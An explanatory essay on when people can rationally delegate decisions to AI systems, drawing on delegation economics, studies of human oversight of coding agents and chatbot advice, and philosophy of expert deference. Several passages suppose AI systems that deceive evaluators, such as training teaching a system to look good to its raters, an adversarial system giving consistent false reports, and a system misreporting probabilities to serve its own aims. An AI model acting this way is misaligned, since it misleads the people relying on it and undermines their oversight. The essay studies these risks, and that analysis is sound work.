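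An AI system could instead report its estimate honestly. The owner could then correct for any bias she knew about and would not need to hand over the decision. Honest reporting weakens the case for discretion, but honesty is hard to verify when she cannot check the estimate.

### When the bias is unknown

Classic models such as Dessein's assume that the principal knows the agent's bias. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) calls this assumption unrealistic for AI systems. Uncertainty about the bias can change the shop owner's decision. Suppose an AI system replaces the buyer, with a 99% chance of ordering 5 coats too many and a 1% chance of ordering 500 too many. Its average squared bias is about 2,525, far more than the 900 she loses by deciding alone, so she should keep the decision even though the system will almost certainly be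 off by only 5. She should hand it over only if the chance of the extreme bias is below about 1 in 286.

Squaring the loss penalizes large biases especially heavily, but any measure that counts a disaster as much worse than many small errors gives a similar result. *Communication Breakdown* (Rush, Smirnov and Wait, 2010) extends the theory to experts whose bias is uncertain. Unlike Dessein, it finds that a principal can do better by keeping control and asking for advice.

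Even moderate uncertainty about an agent's aims can cancel the benefit of better information. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it closed and get nothing. If she always opens it, she gets 2 on average. Bob can rule out one of the two values that aren't in the box before he decides. If he wanted what Alice wants, she would get about 2.33 on average by letting him choose. But he either overvalues whatever is in the box by 4 or undervalues it by 3, with equal probability, so she gets only about 1.92, which is less than if she always opened the box herself.

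Bias can also depend on the circumstances. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) includes agents whose preferred action moves further from the principal's as conditions change. A purchasing system might be off by 5 coats on an ordinary order and by hundreds on a large one, so experience with ordinary orders would make it look safer than it is.

The owner can keep most of the benefit by limiting the system's discretion. If it must stay within 60 coats of her own estimate, her average loss even with the extreme version is only about 4,500, down from 250,000. Her average loss from delegating is then roughly 70, which is much better than 900. This works even if she doesn't know which version she has, as long as the system cannot get around the limit.

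*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about medical treatment. A decision maker knows that 40% of patients need a risky treatment. She gains 1 for each patient she treats correctly and loses 1 for each she treats needlessly, so without further information she treats nobody. She then lets an AI system use a new attribute that divides the patients into groups of 40% and 60%. At best, the smaller group is exactly the patients who need treatment and the system reports this, so she treats them and gains an average of 0.4 per patient.

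At worst, the system falsely reports that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two-thirds of the larger group do. Since two-thirds of 60% is 40%, the report is consistent with everything she knows. She treats the whole larger group, none of whom needs it, and loses 0.6 per patient. If these were the only two possibilities, she would have to be more than 60% confident in the system before using it.

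She can limit the damage by choosing how many patients the system may influence. If 25% of patients need treatment and the system gets only an attribute that singles out 1% of patients, it can cause needless treatment for at most that 1%. As she worries more about the worst case, she should withdraw the system first from groups where she is already fairly sure whether patients need treatment, and last from groups where the chance that a patient needs it is close to 50%. This agrees with Dessein's result, since she relies on the system longest where she knows least. Fudenberg and Liang assume that a bad system works directly against her. That assumption is more pessimistic than most descriptions of AI errors, but the resulting limit on the damage holds whatever the system's motives.

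Herrmann and colleagues prove that letting an agent decide in every possible situation is rational only if its values are very close to the principal's. Letting it decide in particular situations can be rational even with considerable misalignment, provided that the agent knows sufficiently more than the principal or can take opportunities the principal cannot. But those extra opportunities can also make delegation much worse if some of them are harmful. Herrmann and colleagues also note that as the stakes rise, trial and error becomes a less useful way to learn where an agent does well.

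### Choosing and shaping the worker

Organizations also employ people whose work nobody can measure well. *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (Ouchi, 1979) explains how organizations control such work. A clothing store can count sales, so it can pay by commission even if its managers don't know what makes a good salesperson. Managers at a tin can factory may be unable to measure each worker's contribution, but they know how the work should be done and can watch whether workers follow the procedure. A research laboratory can do neither, because results may take years to appear and nobody can write down the steps that lead to a discovery. It relies instead on careful selection and on long training that teaches people the standards of their profession, which Ouchi calls clan control.

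AI companies do something similar when they train a system on examples of good conduct, test several versions and release the one that behaves best. Like the laboratory, they can shape the worker's aims. *Bayesian Persuasion under Bias Management* (2026) analyzes a principal who can shift an agent's objective but cannot rewrite it, which reasonably describes training. A company can also copy a trained system as often as it likes, whereas each scientist needs years of education. But all the copies share any flaw left by training, while a laboratory's scientists come from different schools and can disagree.

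Clan control depends on shared goals, which AI systems may not have. *Markets, Bureaucracies, and Clans* (Ouchi, 1980) argues that clans are efficient when performance is hard to judge and members' goals largely agree. None of the mechanisms Ouchi describes works well when performance is very hard to judge and goals conflict sharply. Colleagues in a laboratory have some evidence that their goals agree because they observe one another for years, often when nobody is being assessed. Experiments with RLHF, however, have shown that training on human approval can teach a system to look good to its evaluators. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that work that is hard to verify, such as open-ended research, requires either highly trusted agents or expensive oversight. If evaluators have little evidence about a system's motives, they must either use expensive oversight or give the system less to do.

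### Competitive pressure

Competition makes expensive oversight harder to sustain. Aghion and Tirole model a principal who can investigate a product her agent proposes before launching it, but who earns nothing from it in the meantime. Suppose the best version would earn $100,000 a week and the proposed one earns $90,000 on average. A week of investigation costs her $90,000 in lost earnings and has roughly a 50% chance of finding the best version. If the product will sell for a year before a rival's replaces it, that chance is worth about $260,000, so she investigates. If it will sell for only ten weeks, the chance is worth about $50,000, so she approves the proposal unexamined. The agent therefore gains real authority when rivals replace products sooner, even though the principal has learned nothing new about him.

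This reasoning is sound as long as the worst outcome is a slightly less profitable product. It leaves out the possibility that the proposal is a disaster, which may justify a delay however short the product's life, and it leaves out harm to other people. Suppose an error in an AI system's work would cost $200,000, and that p is 0.005 and q is 0.1. A $50 check is then worth $100 in total, but only $25 to the company if customers and bystanders bear three-quarters of the loss. A rival that skips the check saves $50 on every piece of work and can charge less. Customers might pay extra for checked work if they could see the difference in quality, but they cannot see it with credence goods.

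If the company had to pay for the whole loss, the check would be worth $100 to it again. However, Aghion and Tirole wrote that a growing number of legal specialists thought directors and parent companies should bear more liability when they oversee fewer activities or agents, because they then have more real control. If courts applied this to AI, a company could reduce its liability by giving each supervisor more AI agents than she could follow.

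## How people behave when they cannot judge the answer

An evaluator who follows these incentives will check less as an AI system's work becomes harder to judge. But people also stop checking work they could judge, because checking is tedious. An employer can pay or remind reviewers to check, but that won't help those who check and still can't judge the work. Records of how people use AI agents seldom distinguish these two problems, though experiments distinguish them somewhat better.

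### Users of a coding agent

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reads files, edits programs and runs commands. By default, users have to approve each action, but they can switch to automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

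Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn is the work the agent does after one instruction.) Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but these figures don't show whether oversight rose or fell overall, because a newcomer can refuse an action at the approval prompt without interrupting. Newcomers may not be judging much at those prompts, though. Users approve 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, and an automatic alternative did at least as well in the company's tests. But most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so the high rate doesn't prove that people approve without looking.

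Some of the growth in discretion seems to have come from users rather than better models. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns (the top 0.1%) grew smoothly from under 25 minutes to over 45, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. The company suggests that regular users had come to trust the agent and were giving it more ambitious tasks, and that the product had improved. Its own staff had some reason to trust the agent. From August to December, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

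Anthropic found that people supervised agents built by its customers less on harder tasks. A person was involved in some way in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. This would fit with people giving up on supervising work they couldn't judge, but Anthropic offers two other explanations. Complex tasks have more steps, which makes approving each one less practical, and they may come disproportionately from experienced users, who tend to supervise less closely anyway.

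Anthropic collected these data on its own products and lists many of their limits. Its model Claude classified the data, and for privacy reasons the researchers could not read the underlying conversations. When they tested the classifier, it sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so 87% and 67% are upper bounds. But customers may also review work later, where Anthropic can't see it. Newcomers start with manual approval because it is the default, so part of the rise in automatic approval may be people changing a setting they never wanted. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months may also have been more willing than most, from the start, to let the agent run on its own.

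Anthropic points out that software is also unusually easy to check. A programmer who approves every action automatically can still run the finished program to see whether it works. In law or medicine, where checking an answer can take as much expertise as producing it, Anthropic expects the shift to be slower or take a different form.

### Why experts hand over more

In about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, experts delegated more per instruction than novices did, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). A typical instruction from a novice set off about 5 actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for one from an expert. We would expect the opposite if people delegated mainly because they couldn't judge the work.

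Expertise here means knowing the task well, and it need not include programming. Anthropic's example of an expert is an accountant who has never used Python but can specify exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce, and who notices the case it mishandles at the end of the month. The agent is a far better programmer, but she can check what the script does to the accounts, so she can safely give the agent long stretches of work.

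The size of the difference is uncertain. When Anthropic compared sessions of the same kind and value, from the same month and similar occupations, each step up its five-point expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions. That makes about 40% more over the four steps from novice to expert, compared with a more than twofold difference in the raw figures. Claude also rated expertise from the same transcripts in which it counted successes, and it treated correcting the agent as a sign of expertise, so a user who happened to catch a mistake would look more expert.

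The number of actions per instruction is also a poor measure of deference. An expert may get more work from one instruction by making it precise, and then check all of that work. In the average session, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and only 20% of those about how to do it. When the agent made more than 80% of the decisions about what to do, it took about 16 actions per turn, twice as many as when the user kept control of the details.

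Novices who ran into trouble gave up more often than other users. Among sessions with errors, failed tests or a frustrated user, 19% of the novices' sessions failed without producing a line of code, compared with 5% to 7% of everyone else's. People who can't judge an AI system's work may therefore stop using it instead of deferring to it, and a study that includes only people who keep using it will miss them.

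### Puzzles people could have solved

Researchers can control whether the AI system is right in an experiment, but not in usage records. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions invite a quick wrong answer. In the original test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents, and people can check either answer in a few seconds by adding.

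In three experiments with 1,372 participants, people could choose to consult a chatbot when answering questions. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on some questions and the tempting wrong one, with a confident explanation, on the others. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. People with access to it got 71.0% right when it was programmed to be correct and 31.5% when it was programmed to be wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they gave its answer 79.8% of the time.

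That last figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of anyway, and those who consulted it may have been the least sure. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. People with access still did slightly better overall, with about 51% right, even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time. If they had behaved the same way regardless of its reliability, access would have helped them as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. Their confidence was harder to justify, averaging 77% compared with 65% for people without the chatbot. It did not fall significantly for those who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot.

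The third experiment tested whether people could have done better. Half of the participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each question whether they had been right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the other participants. They also accepted its correct answers slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they weren't just growing suspicious of all its answers. On a question without the chatbot, 64.2% of them were right, compared with 42.4% of the others.

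Many people, then, could have checked the answer but did not. But even with payment and feedback, participants followed the chatbot's wrong answers more than half the time, and over a third still failed the question they had to answer alone. The puzzles may have been too hard for some of them. Shaw and Nave introduced payment and feedback together, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from extra effort and how much from learning that the chatbot made mistakes.

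Shaw and Nave call uncritical acceptance of an AI system's answers "cognitive surrender," but they don't think it is always irrational. *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), an account of the research by Wharton Executive Education, part of their own business school, notes that deferring may be entirely rational on well-defined tasks where AI is more accurate. Nave's standard for a good system is that it helps people when it is right and doesn't harm them when it is wrong. A system could meet that standard on these puzzles if people tested its answers before accepting them, but the standard is much harder to meet when people have no way to test the answers.

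### Questions nobody could work out

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked participants about small visual details in films that nobody can work out by reasoning, such as the color of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could decline to answer, and the researchers measured how often they did. The AI advice came from Step 3.5 Flash, a model that got these questions wrong almost every time.

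In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could ask AI for advice declined 6%. When the experiment was repeated with prerecorded advice, the figures were 44% and 3%. Across the unpaid groups in all the experiments, people without AI answered 27.5% of all questions correctly, compared with 9.2% for people with it, so some people with AI must have missed questions they would otherwise have got right. In the experiment that measured confidence, participants with nothing at stake averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

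Money made only a small difference. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money if they declined. When the researchers repeated these terms before every question, people with AI declined 8% of the time instead of 2%. They also asked for less advice, and their share of correct answers rose from 11% to 16%. In another experiment, where the advice appeared automatically, unpaid participants declined 1% of the questions, compared with 35% without AI.

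Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But whether relying on advice is sensible depends on what a person has reason to believe about it, and nobody had told the participants how bad this model was at film trivia. The researchers also tried three stronger models, which were often right on every question except the hardest. People used to such models had some reason to expect a correct answer.

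Under the payment terms, a person should answer if she thinks she is more likely than not to be right. Paid participants with access to AI reported an average confidence of 73.5, so answering made sense by their own estimate. But they were correct about 17% of the time and lost an average of roughly 6 cents per question, while people without AI lost about 1 cent. They trusted the advice too much, and nothing in the task could have corrected this because they never learned which answers were right.

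Payment seems to have helped Shaw and Nave's participants, who could work out the answers, more than it helped people trying to recall a film. The comparison is loose, because the two teams measured different things and only Shaw and Nave's participants got feedback, but it fits the view that incentives help mainly when people have some way to check. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude from the effect of payment that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgment, not their capacity to do so. That is true of the capacity to say "I don't know," which everyone had, but less clearly true of the capacity to recognize a wrong answer.

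The experiments also do not show whether people would decline to answer less often by the same amount if the advice were usually correct. Fewer refusals would not be a fault in that case, because answering would often be the better choice.

### Advisers that are always wrong

A person who can't judge single answers might still notice over time that an adviser is unreliable. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, using 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability. After answering all of them, each participant discussed five with an adviser and could change each answer after discussing it. The adviser was a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. For some participants, it argued for the correct answer in all of the first four conversations; for others, it did so in half of them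 or in none. The fifth conversation was the test, in which the adviser always disagreed with the participant.

In the first experiment, participants saw the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, the adviser whose first four answers had been right persuaded 95% of them, and the one whose first four had been wrong persuaded 61%. In the second experiment, participants never saw the correct answers, and the figures were 90% and 89%, so the earlier wrong answers made almost no difference.

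In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the participant had felt unsure about. A third experiment made persuasion much harder by choosing a question the participant had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and having the adviser argue for the wrong answer. When participants were told whether the adviser had been right on the earlier questions, it persuaded 67% of them if it had been right and 21% if it had been wrong on all four. When they weren't told, the rates were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be chance.

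These participants could partly judge what they heard. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, which also concerned questions they felt confident about, people without feedback accepted 81% of the true answers that contradicted their own and 48% of the false ones. They often resisted a bad argument but did not trust the adviser less afterward. When they did recognize that an adviser was unreliable, they couldn't tell why. In the first experiment, participants whose adviser was always wrong rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely, although the researchers had instructed the adviser to mislead them.

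People were better at telling true advice from false when they were more confident to begin with. Pooling the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that people who started out 90% confident were 17 percentage points more likely to accept a true answer than a false one. For people who were 50% confident, the difference was about 1 point. Of the results from these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that people defer indiscriminately when they can't judge the answer. However, confident people were not necessarily competent, since half of the confident answers that the researchers selected for the first four conversations were wrong.

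The experiments partly measured persuasion rather than deference. In the third experiment, a one-line message giving only the supposed answer changed 17% of final answers, while a conversation changed 42%. People in conversations had heard reasons, and many presumably found them convincing. An evaluator who is misled by an AI system's explanation has still assessed its reasons, but badly.

In most of the experiments' comparisons, people trusted the adviser highly at the start and lost trust only when they saw mistakes, although the researchers had expected them to distrust it until it proved itself. In a fourth experiment, AI advisers changed 83% of participants' minds in their first disagreement, while human advisers, who were other participants with the same instructions, changed 50%. A perfect record over four questions raised the AI figure only to 90%. If people treat real systems the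 same way, they will give a system some discretion before it has earned it and continue to do so unless they see it make mistakes, which they rarely will when the work is hard to judge.

### Novices and experts

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reviews research finding that novices tend to rely on AI advice too much and experts too little. In one study, experienced radiologists were more likely than novices to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis, while novices were more easily misled by incorrect advice. Professional forecasters also discounted an algorithm's advice more than laypeople did, which reduced their accuracy.

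Wolczynski and colleagues think the main cause is how competent people feel. In their own experiment, participants made personal finance decisions with AI advice that was always appropriate, and they never learned whether they or the system had been right. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted less of the advice as the session went on. The decline was smaller when the system advised on only some of the decisions, chosen at random. The researchers attribute the decline to the effort of repeatedly comparing advice with one's own judgment. If they are right, experts may start to ignore a good system just because they are tired of evaluating it.

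*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared how well 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. The researchers fixed the accuracy of the AI advice at 80%. On the items where the advice was wrong, both groups made the wrong choice slightly more than half the time without it. Seeing the advice raised the error rate to about 70% among the tutors and about 80% among the other participants.

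The tutors also rejected more of the correct advice. With AI help they were right about 72% of the time and the other participants about 76%. Both groups would have done better to accept all the advice because, as in the X-ray example, they were overriding a more reliable judge. The tutors' resistance had little to do with superior skill, since they scored 69.6% working alone and the other participants scored 71.4%. Everyone had completed a short training module on effective praise beforehand, which may have removed whatever advantage the tutors had. Perhaps the tutors differed only in thinking of themselves as experts, though they were also much younger, with an average age of 22 compared with 39.

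### The missing experiment

No study has isolated the effect of the competence gap. The gap usually widens because the AI system improves, and a better system is also more reliable, which is a good reason to trust it more. To separate the effect of the gap from that of reliability, researchers would have to hold reliability fixed and vary the evaluators' ability. Chen and colleagues held reliability fixed, but their tutors and non-tutors turned out to be about equally able. Wolczynski and colleagues also kept the quality of the advice constant, but they measured how expert people felt they were and did not assign expertise at random.

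To test whether people defer because they can't judge the advice, researchers could teach a random half of the participants to recognize fractures on X-rays and then give everyone the same advice, correct 90% of the time. If inability to judge does cause deference, the untrained half should accept more of the advice, including more of the wrong advice. The researchers could also give some people in each half a quick and accurate way to test an answer. If untrained people accepted errors only when they lacked the test, that would suggest they were unable to check. Anyone who had the test but didn't use it would have been unwilling to check.

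Such an experiment should also let participants decide how many of the system's later answers to accept unseen. Laboratory studies so far have measured only whether people adopt an answer in front of them. Only usage records like Anthropic's bear on whether people who can't judge a system's answers also choose to see fewer of them.

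## When it is rational to adopt another's judgment

It is sometimes right to accept an answer one can't judge, even though many participants in these experiments trusted advice they had little reason to trust. Suppose a CT scan shows a small nodule in a man's lung. About 20% of such nodules at the hospital turn out to be cancer, and his doctor sees nothing in the image that changes her estimate from 20%. An AI system that reads scans estimates the probability at 90%. She has to decide how far to move toward 90% and how to account for any reasons she has to doubt it.

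### Matching the source's probability

Philosophers often describe complete deference in terms of probability. A person treats a source as an expert on a claim H if, given that the source's probability for H is x, her own probability is also x:

P(H | the source's probability for H is x) = x

A doctor who treated the system as an expert would therefore move all the way to 90%. *Expert deference as a belief revision schema* (Roussos, 2020) quotes Haim Gaifman's version of this definition, in which an expert is someone whose probability a person adopts just from learning it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Chance versus Randomness*, objective chance plays the same role. Someone who knows only that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads should be 50% confident that it will.

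Bas van Fraassen's Reflection principle applies the test to a person's own future self. If she knows that tomorrow she will be 25% confident of rain, she should be 25% confident of it now. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2006) discusses exceptions. A man who expects that at midnight he will be drunk and confident that he can drive should not be confident now that he will be able to drive then. Philosophers now use "Reflection" for any rule of this form, whoever the expert is.

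The doctor could also reach 90% by ordinary reasoning from evidence. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 nodules are cancer, and the system reports 90% for 900 of the cancers and for 100 of the 8,000 benign nodules. Of the 1,000 nodules rated 90%, 900 are cancer, so 90% is the right figure. A source is calibrated if its probabilities match the frequencies in this way.

People rarely have such numbers, and Roussos thinks this way of reasoning is generally too demanding. They would need to judge in advance how likely every source was to make every possible report, including reports about things they had never considered, as when an AI system names a disease the doctor has never heard of. Adopting the source's number is much easier. Real experts are not perfectly calibrated, but Roussos thinks it can be reasonable to treat them as if they were, because people usually don't know in which direction the experts'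 errors lie and would still do better using the experts' estimates than their own.

The test can apply to one claim at a time or to all of a source's probabilities at once, and Gaifman found a case in which the results differ. Suppose the doctor thinks an infection, a scar and a tumor are equally likely. If it is an infection, the source splits its probability evenly between infection and scar. If it is a scar, the source splits it between scar and tumor, and if it is a tumor, between tumor and infection. If she learns only that the source gives a tumor 50%, she can rule out only an infection, so her own probability for a tumor is also 50%. But if she learned all of the source's probabilities, she would know the diagnosis, even though the source's probability would still be split between two. Gallow proves in *Local and Global Deference* that the results differ only for sources with this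 circular pattern. Adding an unrelated coin flip to the possibilities removes even this difference, so the difference has little practical importance.

### Knowing more and reasoning better

*Two mistakes about credence and chance* (Hall, 2004) distinguishes database experts, who have more information, from analyst experts, who are better at assessing it. A judge in a criminal trial may rely on an eyewitness as a database expert, although the witness is no better than anyone else at drawing conclusions. She may rely on a psychiatrist as an analyst expert, even if the psychiatrist knows less about the crime than she does.

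The difference matters when the person deferring knows something that the source doesn't. Elga imagines that he has secretly been seeding the clouds while his weather forecaster, who is unaware of this, gives rain a probability of 5%. He shouldn't adopt her 5%, but he shouldn't ignore her judgment either. He should believe what she would believe if she knew about the seeding. If X is the extra information and P′ stands for the source's probabilities, the rule becomes:

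P(H | the source's probabilities are P′) = P′(H | X)

The doctor may be in the same position. Suppose the system is given only the image, and she knows that the patient is 25 and has never smoked. If only 5% of nodules in such patients are cancer, then 10,000 of them include 500 cancers. Assuming the system reads these patients' scans as accurately as other patients' scans, it will report 90% for 225 of the cancers and about 119 of the benign nodules. When it reports 90% for one of these patients, the right probability is therefore about 65%, which takes into account both the image and the patient's history, whereas 90% and 5% each leave one out.

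If the system accepts text, the doctor can type in the history and ask again. Otherwise she has to make the correction herself, and she could easily get it wrong. The system's figure may already reflect that the patient is young and has never smoked, based on the condition of the lungs. Lowering it to 65% would then count the same facts twice. To avoid this, she needs to know which facts the figure already reflects, even if she couldn't have read the scan as well as the system did.

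Elga thinks that complete deference is rarely reasonable outside idealized cases. If his forecaster were confident that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, he would conclude that she was crazy. The same reasoning applies to a very accurate AI system. Suppose that among a million scans that look completely clear to a doctor, the system reports a 90% chance of cancer for 250 patients with hidden cancers and, because of a software fault, for 1,000 healthy patients. Only a fifth of these patients have cancer, so when the system reports 90% for a clear-looking scan, the doctor should put the chance at 20%, even if the system is far better than she is at reading scans overall. She should still take the report seriously, perhaps by repeating the scan to see whether the system flags it again.

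### Sources that doubt themselves

Good experts are often unsure how good they are. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) calls such experts modest, and the simple test, Reflection, fails for them. Suppose the hospital has two AI systems, A and B, and the doctor wants to defer to whichever reads scans better. System A assigns an 80% probability to being the better one. If she supposes that A is better, the test tells her to adopt all of A's opinions, including its 80% probability that it is better. But under that supposition, the laws of probability require her to be 100% confident that A is better. Reflection therefore makes it impossible to defer to a source unless one is sure that it isn't modest.

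Under New Reflection, a popular repair, people should adopt the opinions that the expert would have after learning that it was the expert. This avoids the contradiction but allows deference to some terrible advisers. Suppose everyone knows that the best available reading of a scan, whatever it is, puts the probability of cancer at 20% when the patient has cancer and at 80% when he doesn't. A system that learned that 20% was the best reading could work out that the patient had cancer. New Reflection depends only on what the system would think after learning this, so a doctor could count it as an expert. But if she used the probabilities it actually gave to choose sides in even-odds bets, she would lose every time.

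Dorst and colleagues propose that deferring to a source means preferring, for any decision, to have it made with the source's probabilities instead of one's own. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust. For any quantity X and any number t:

E(X | the source's estimate of X is at least t) ≥ t

E is the person's own estimate. If she learns only that the source's estimate is at least t, her estimate must then be at least t. For a yes-or-no claim, the estimate is the probability that the claim is true.

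Total Trust allows a person to defer to a modest expert. In an example adapted from Dorst and colleagues, a doctor is initially 50% confident that her patient has cancer. She knows that the best reading of the scan puts cancer at 90% if he has it and at 20% if he doesn't. If she learns that the best reading is 90%, she becomes certain he has it. This violates Reflection, which requires her confidence to be exactly 90%, but not Total Trust, which requires only that it be at least 90%. She is right to want decisions based on the best reading instead of her own 50%, because the best reading is closer to the truth whether or not he has cancer.

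A person can also trust a source that has no self-doubt without matching its numbers. The essay *Local Trust* gives the example of a weather forecaster who is slightly overconfident when she gives a 75% chance of rain. The table applies the same idea to 1,000 patients at a specialist clinic, 400 of whom have cancer.

| System's probability of cancer | Patients | Patients with cancer | Share with cancer |
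|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 0 | 0% |
| 25% | 500 | 175 | 35% |
| 75% | 250 | 175 | 70% |
| 100% | 50 | 50 | 100% |

The system's middle probabilities are too extreme, so the doctor shouldn't copy them. But exactly 75% of the patients it gives at least a 75% probability of cancer have it, as do exactly 25% of those it gives at most a 25% probability. She can therefore trust the system about cancer in the sense that matters for decisions.

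Suppose that treating a patient gains 2 if he has cancer and loses 1 if he doesn't, so treatment is worthwhile when the probability of cancer is above one-third. Without the system, the doctor knows only that 40% of patients have cancer, so she treats everyone, for a total gain of 200. If she treats only patients whose probability from the system is above one-third, the total gain is 375. Following the system's probabilities would also be at least as good as deciding without them for any other gain and loss from treatment.

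She can do better still by using the table, which shows that when the system reports 25%, the true figure is 35%. She then treats those patients too and gains 400. *Local Trust* points out that a person's own knowledge can add to a source's judgment even when she would rather follow that source than decide without it. Here she adds knowledge of the system's record, which requires no skill at reading scans.

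It can be rational to trust a source on every yes-or-no question but not to let it decide. Dorst and colleagues give a counterexample that can be illustrated with a choice of drug. A doctor thinks there is a 17% chance of an infection, a 56% chance of a scar and a 27% chance of cancer. An antibiotic gains 29 if it is an infection, loses 3 if it is a scar and loses 13 if it delays treatment for cancer. By her probabilities, the drug loses 0.26 on average. The source's probabilities depend on which diagnosis is true, but they favor the drug in all three cases. She already knows this, so she learns nothing from its recommendation. Yet the source's probabilities can be set so that she is still right to follow it on every yes-or-no question about the diagnosis. Total Trust excludes this source because it covers estimates of any quantity, including the benefit of a drug.

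A person also has Total Trust in a source exactly when they expect its estimates to be more accurate than their own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. The system in the table has an average squared error, one common measure, of about 0.17, compared with 0.24 for a doctor who always says 40%. A better score on one measure doesn't guarantee that the source is better for every decision, because different decisions depend on different parts of the probability scale.

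These conditions all concern what the source believes, but the doctor sees only what it reports. Suppose the system in the table has learned to keep the number of treatments down, and reports 25% whenever its real probability is 75%. Its beliefs are as good as before, but if she treats only when the reported probability is above one-third, she now treats 50 patients and gains 100, half of what she would gain by ignoring the system. The decisions in Dorst and colleagues' theorem also combine the source's probabilities with the person's own aims, so the theorem does not justify letting the system choose treatments to serve its own aims.

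### Whether to set one's own reasons aside

A doctor who trusts the system may still have reasons of her own, but she usually has no data showing how much weight to give them. Suppose she notices that the nodule has a smooth edge, which is more common in benign nodules. She could lower the system's estimate of the chance of cancer somewhat, or she could ignore the edge.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority's decision should replace the reasons it is based on. Two parties who take a dispute to an arbitrator should not add the ruling to their original arguments and weigh everything again, because the arbitrator has already weighed those arguments. Linda Zagzebski extended this idea, called preemption, from action to belief. Once the doctor has an authority's verdict on the scan, she should stop relying on her own reading. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), a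 study of teams of AI models, uses the same idea, describing proper deference to a recognized expert as replacing the layperson's reasoning. One reason for preemption is that if the doctor lowered the system's figure because of the smooth edge, she would probably be counting the edge twice, since the system has also seen it.

The main argument for preemption is based on track records. If a source is more reliable than the doctor, she does best by adopting its verdicts, and mixing in her own judgment risks making them worse. This is certainly right about overriding the source, since a reviewer who can't tell which cases she judges better only loses accuracy by overruling a better judge. It is less clearly right about weighing the two judgments together, which can be more accurate than relying on either alone.

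Suppose the doctor and the system both measure a nodule's width, with independent errors that are typically 2 millimeters for her and 1 millimeter for the system. The system's average squared error is 1. If she averages the two measurements, the average squared error rises to (1 + 4)/4 = 1.25. But if she gives her own measurement a weight of 20%, it falls to 0.8² × 1 + 0.2² × 4 = 0.8. Combining the measurements is more accurate than using the system's alone only if she gives hers a weight below 40%.

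Weighing the two judgments helps less as the competence gap widens. If the doctor's typical error is 10 millimeters, the best weight for her measurement is about 1%, which reduces the squared error by about 1%. A weight above 2% makes the result worse than the system's measurement alone. If her errors consist of the system's errors plus extra errors of her own, her measurement adds nothing at any weight. Preemption is therefore a sensible policy for someone who is much less accurate than the source and has no separate information. A doctor who is nearly as accurate as the system, or who knows something it doesn't, would lose more accuracy under this policy.

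Preemption also protects people from giving their own judgment too much weight. The tutors who rejected correct advice on praising students would have done better to accept all of it. A doctor who can't judge the scan may also be unable to judge how much weight her opinion of it deserves.

Critics of preemption defend the total evidence view, on which a person should weigh an authority's verdict as strong evidence alongside her own reasons. Lange lists Jennifer Lackey, Christoph Jäger and Katherine Dormandy among its supporters. Lackey thinks of experts as advisers rather than authorities, partly because experts often disagree. A patient whose two experts disagree can't replace his own reasons with both verdicts, but he can weigh both as advice.

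The simplest objection is that authorities are fallible and may miss something a layperson knows. A patient might remember inhaling a peanut a month ago, which could explain a shadow on his lung. Lackey objects that preemption can trap people in irrational or corrupt communities. Someone whose community has taught him to trust a bad authority would have to set aside the reasons that might have led him to question it. Jäger and Dormandy object that preemption cuts people off from their own grounds for belief. If the doctor replaces her reasoning with a bare "90%," she may no longer be able to explain her conclusion or tell what would change it.

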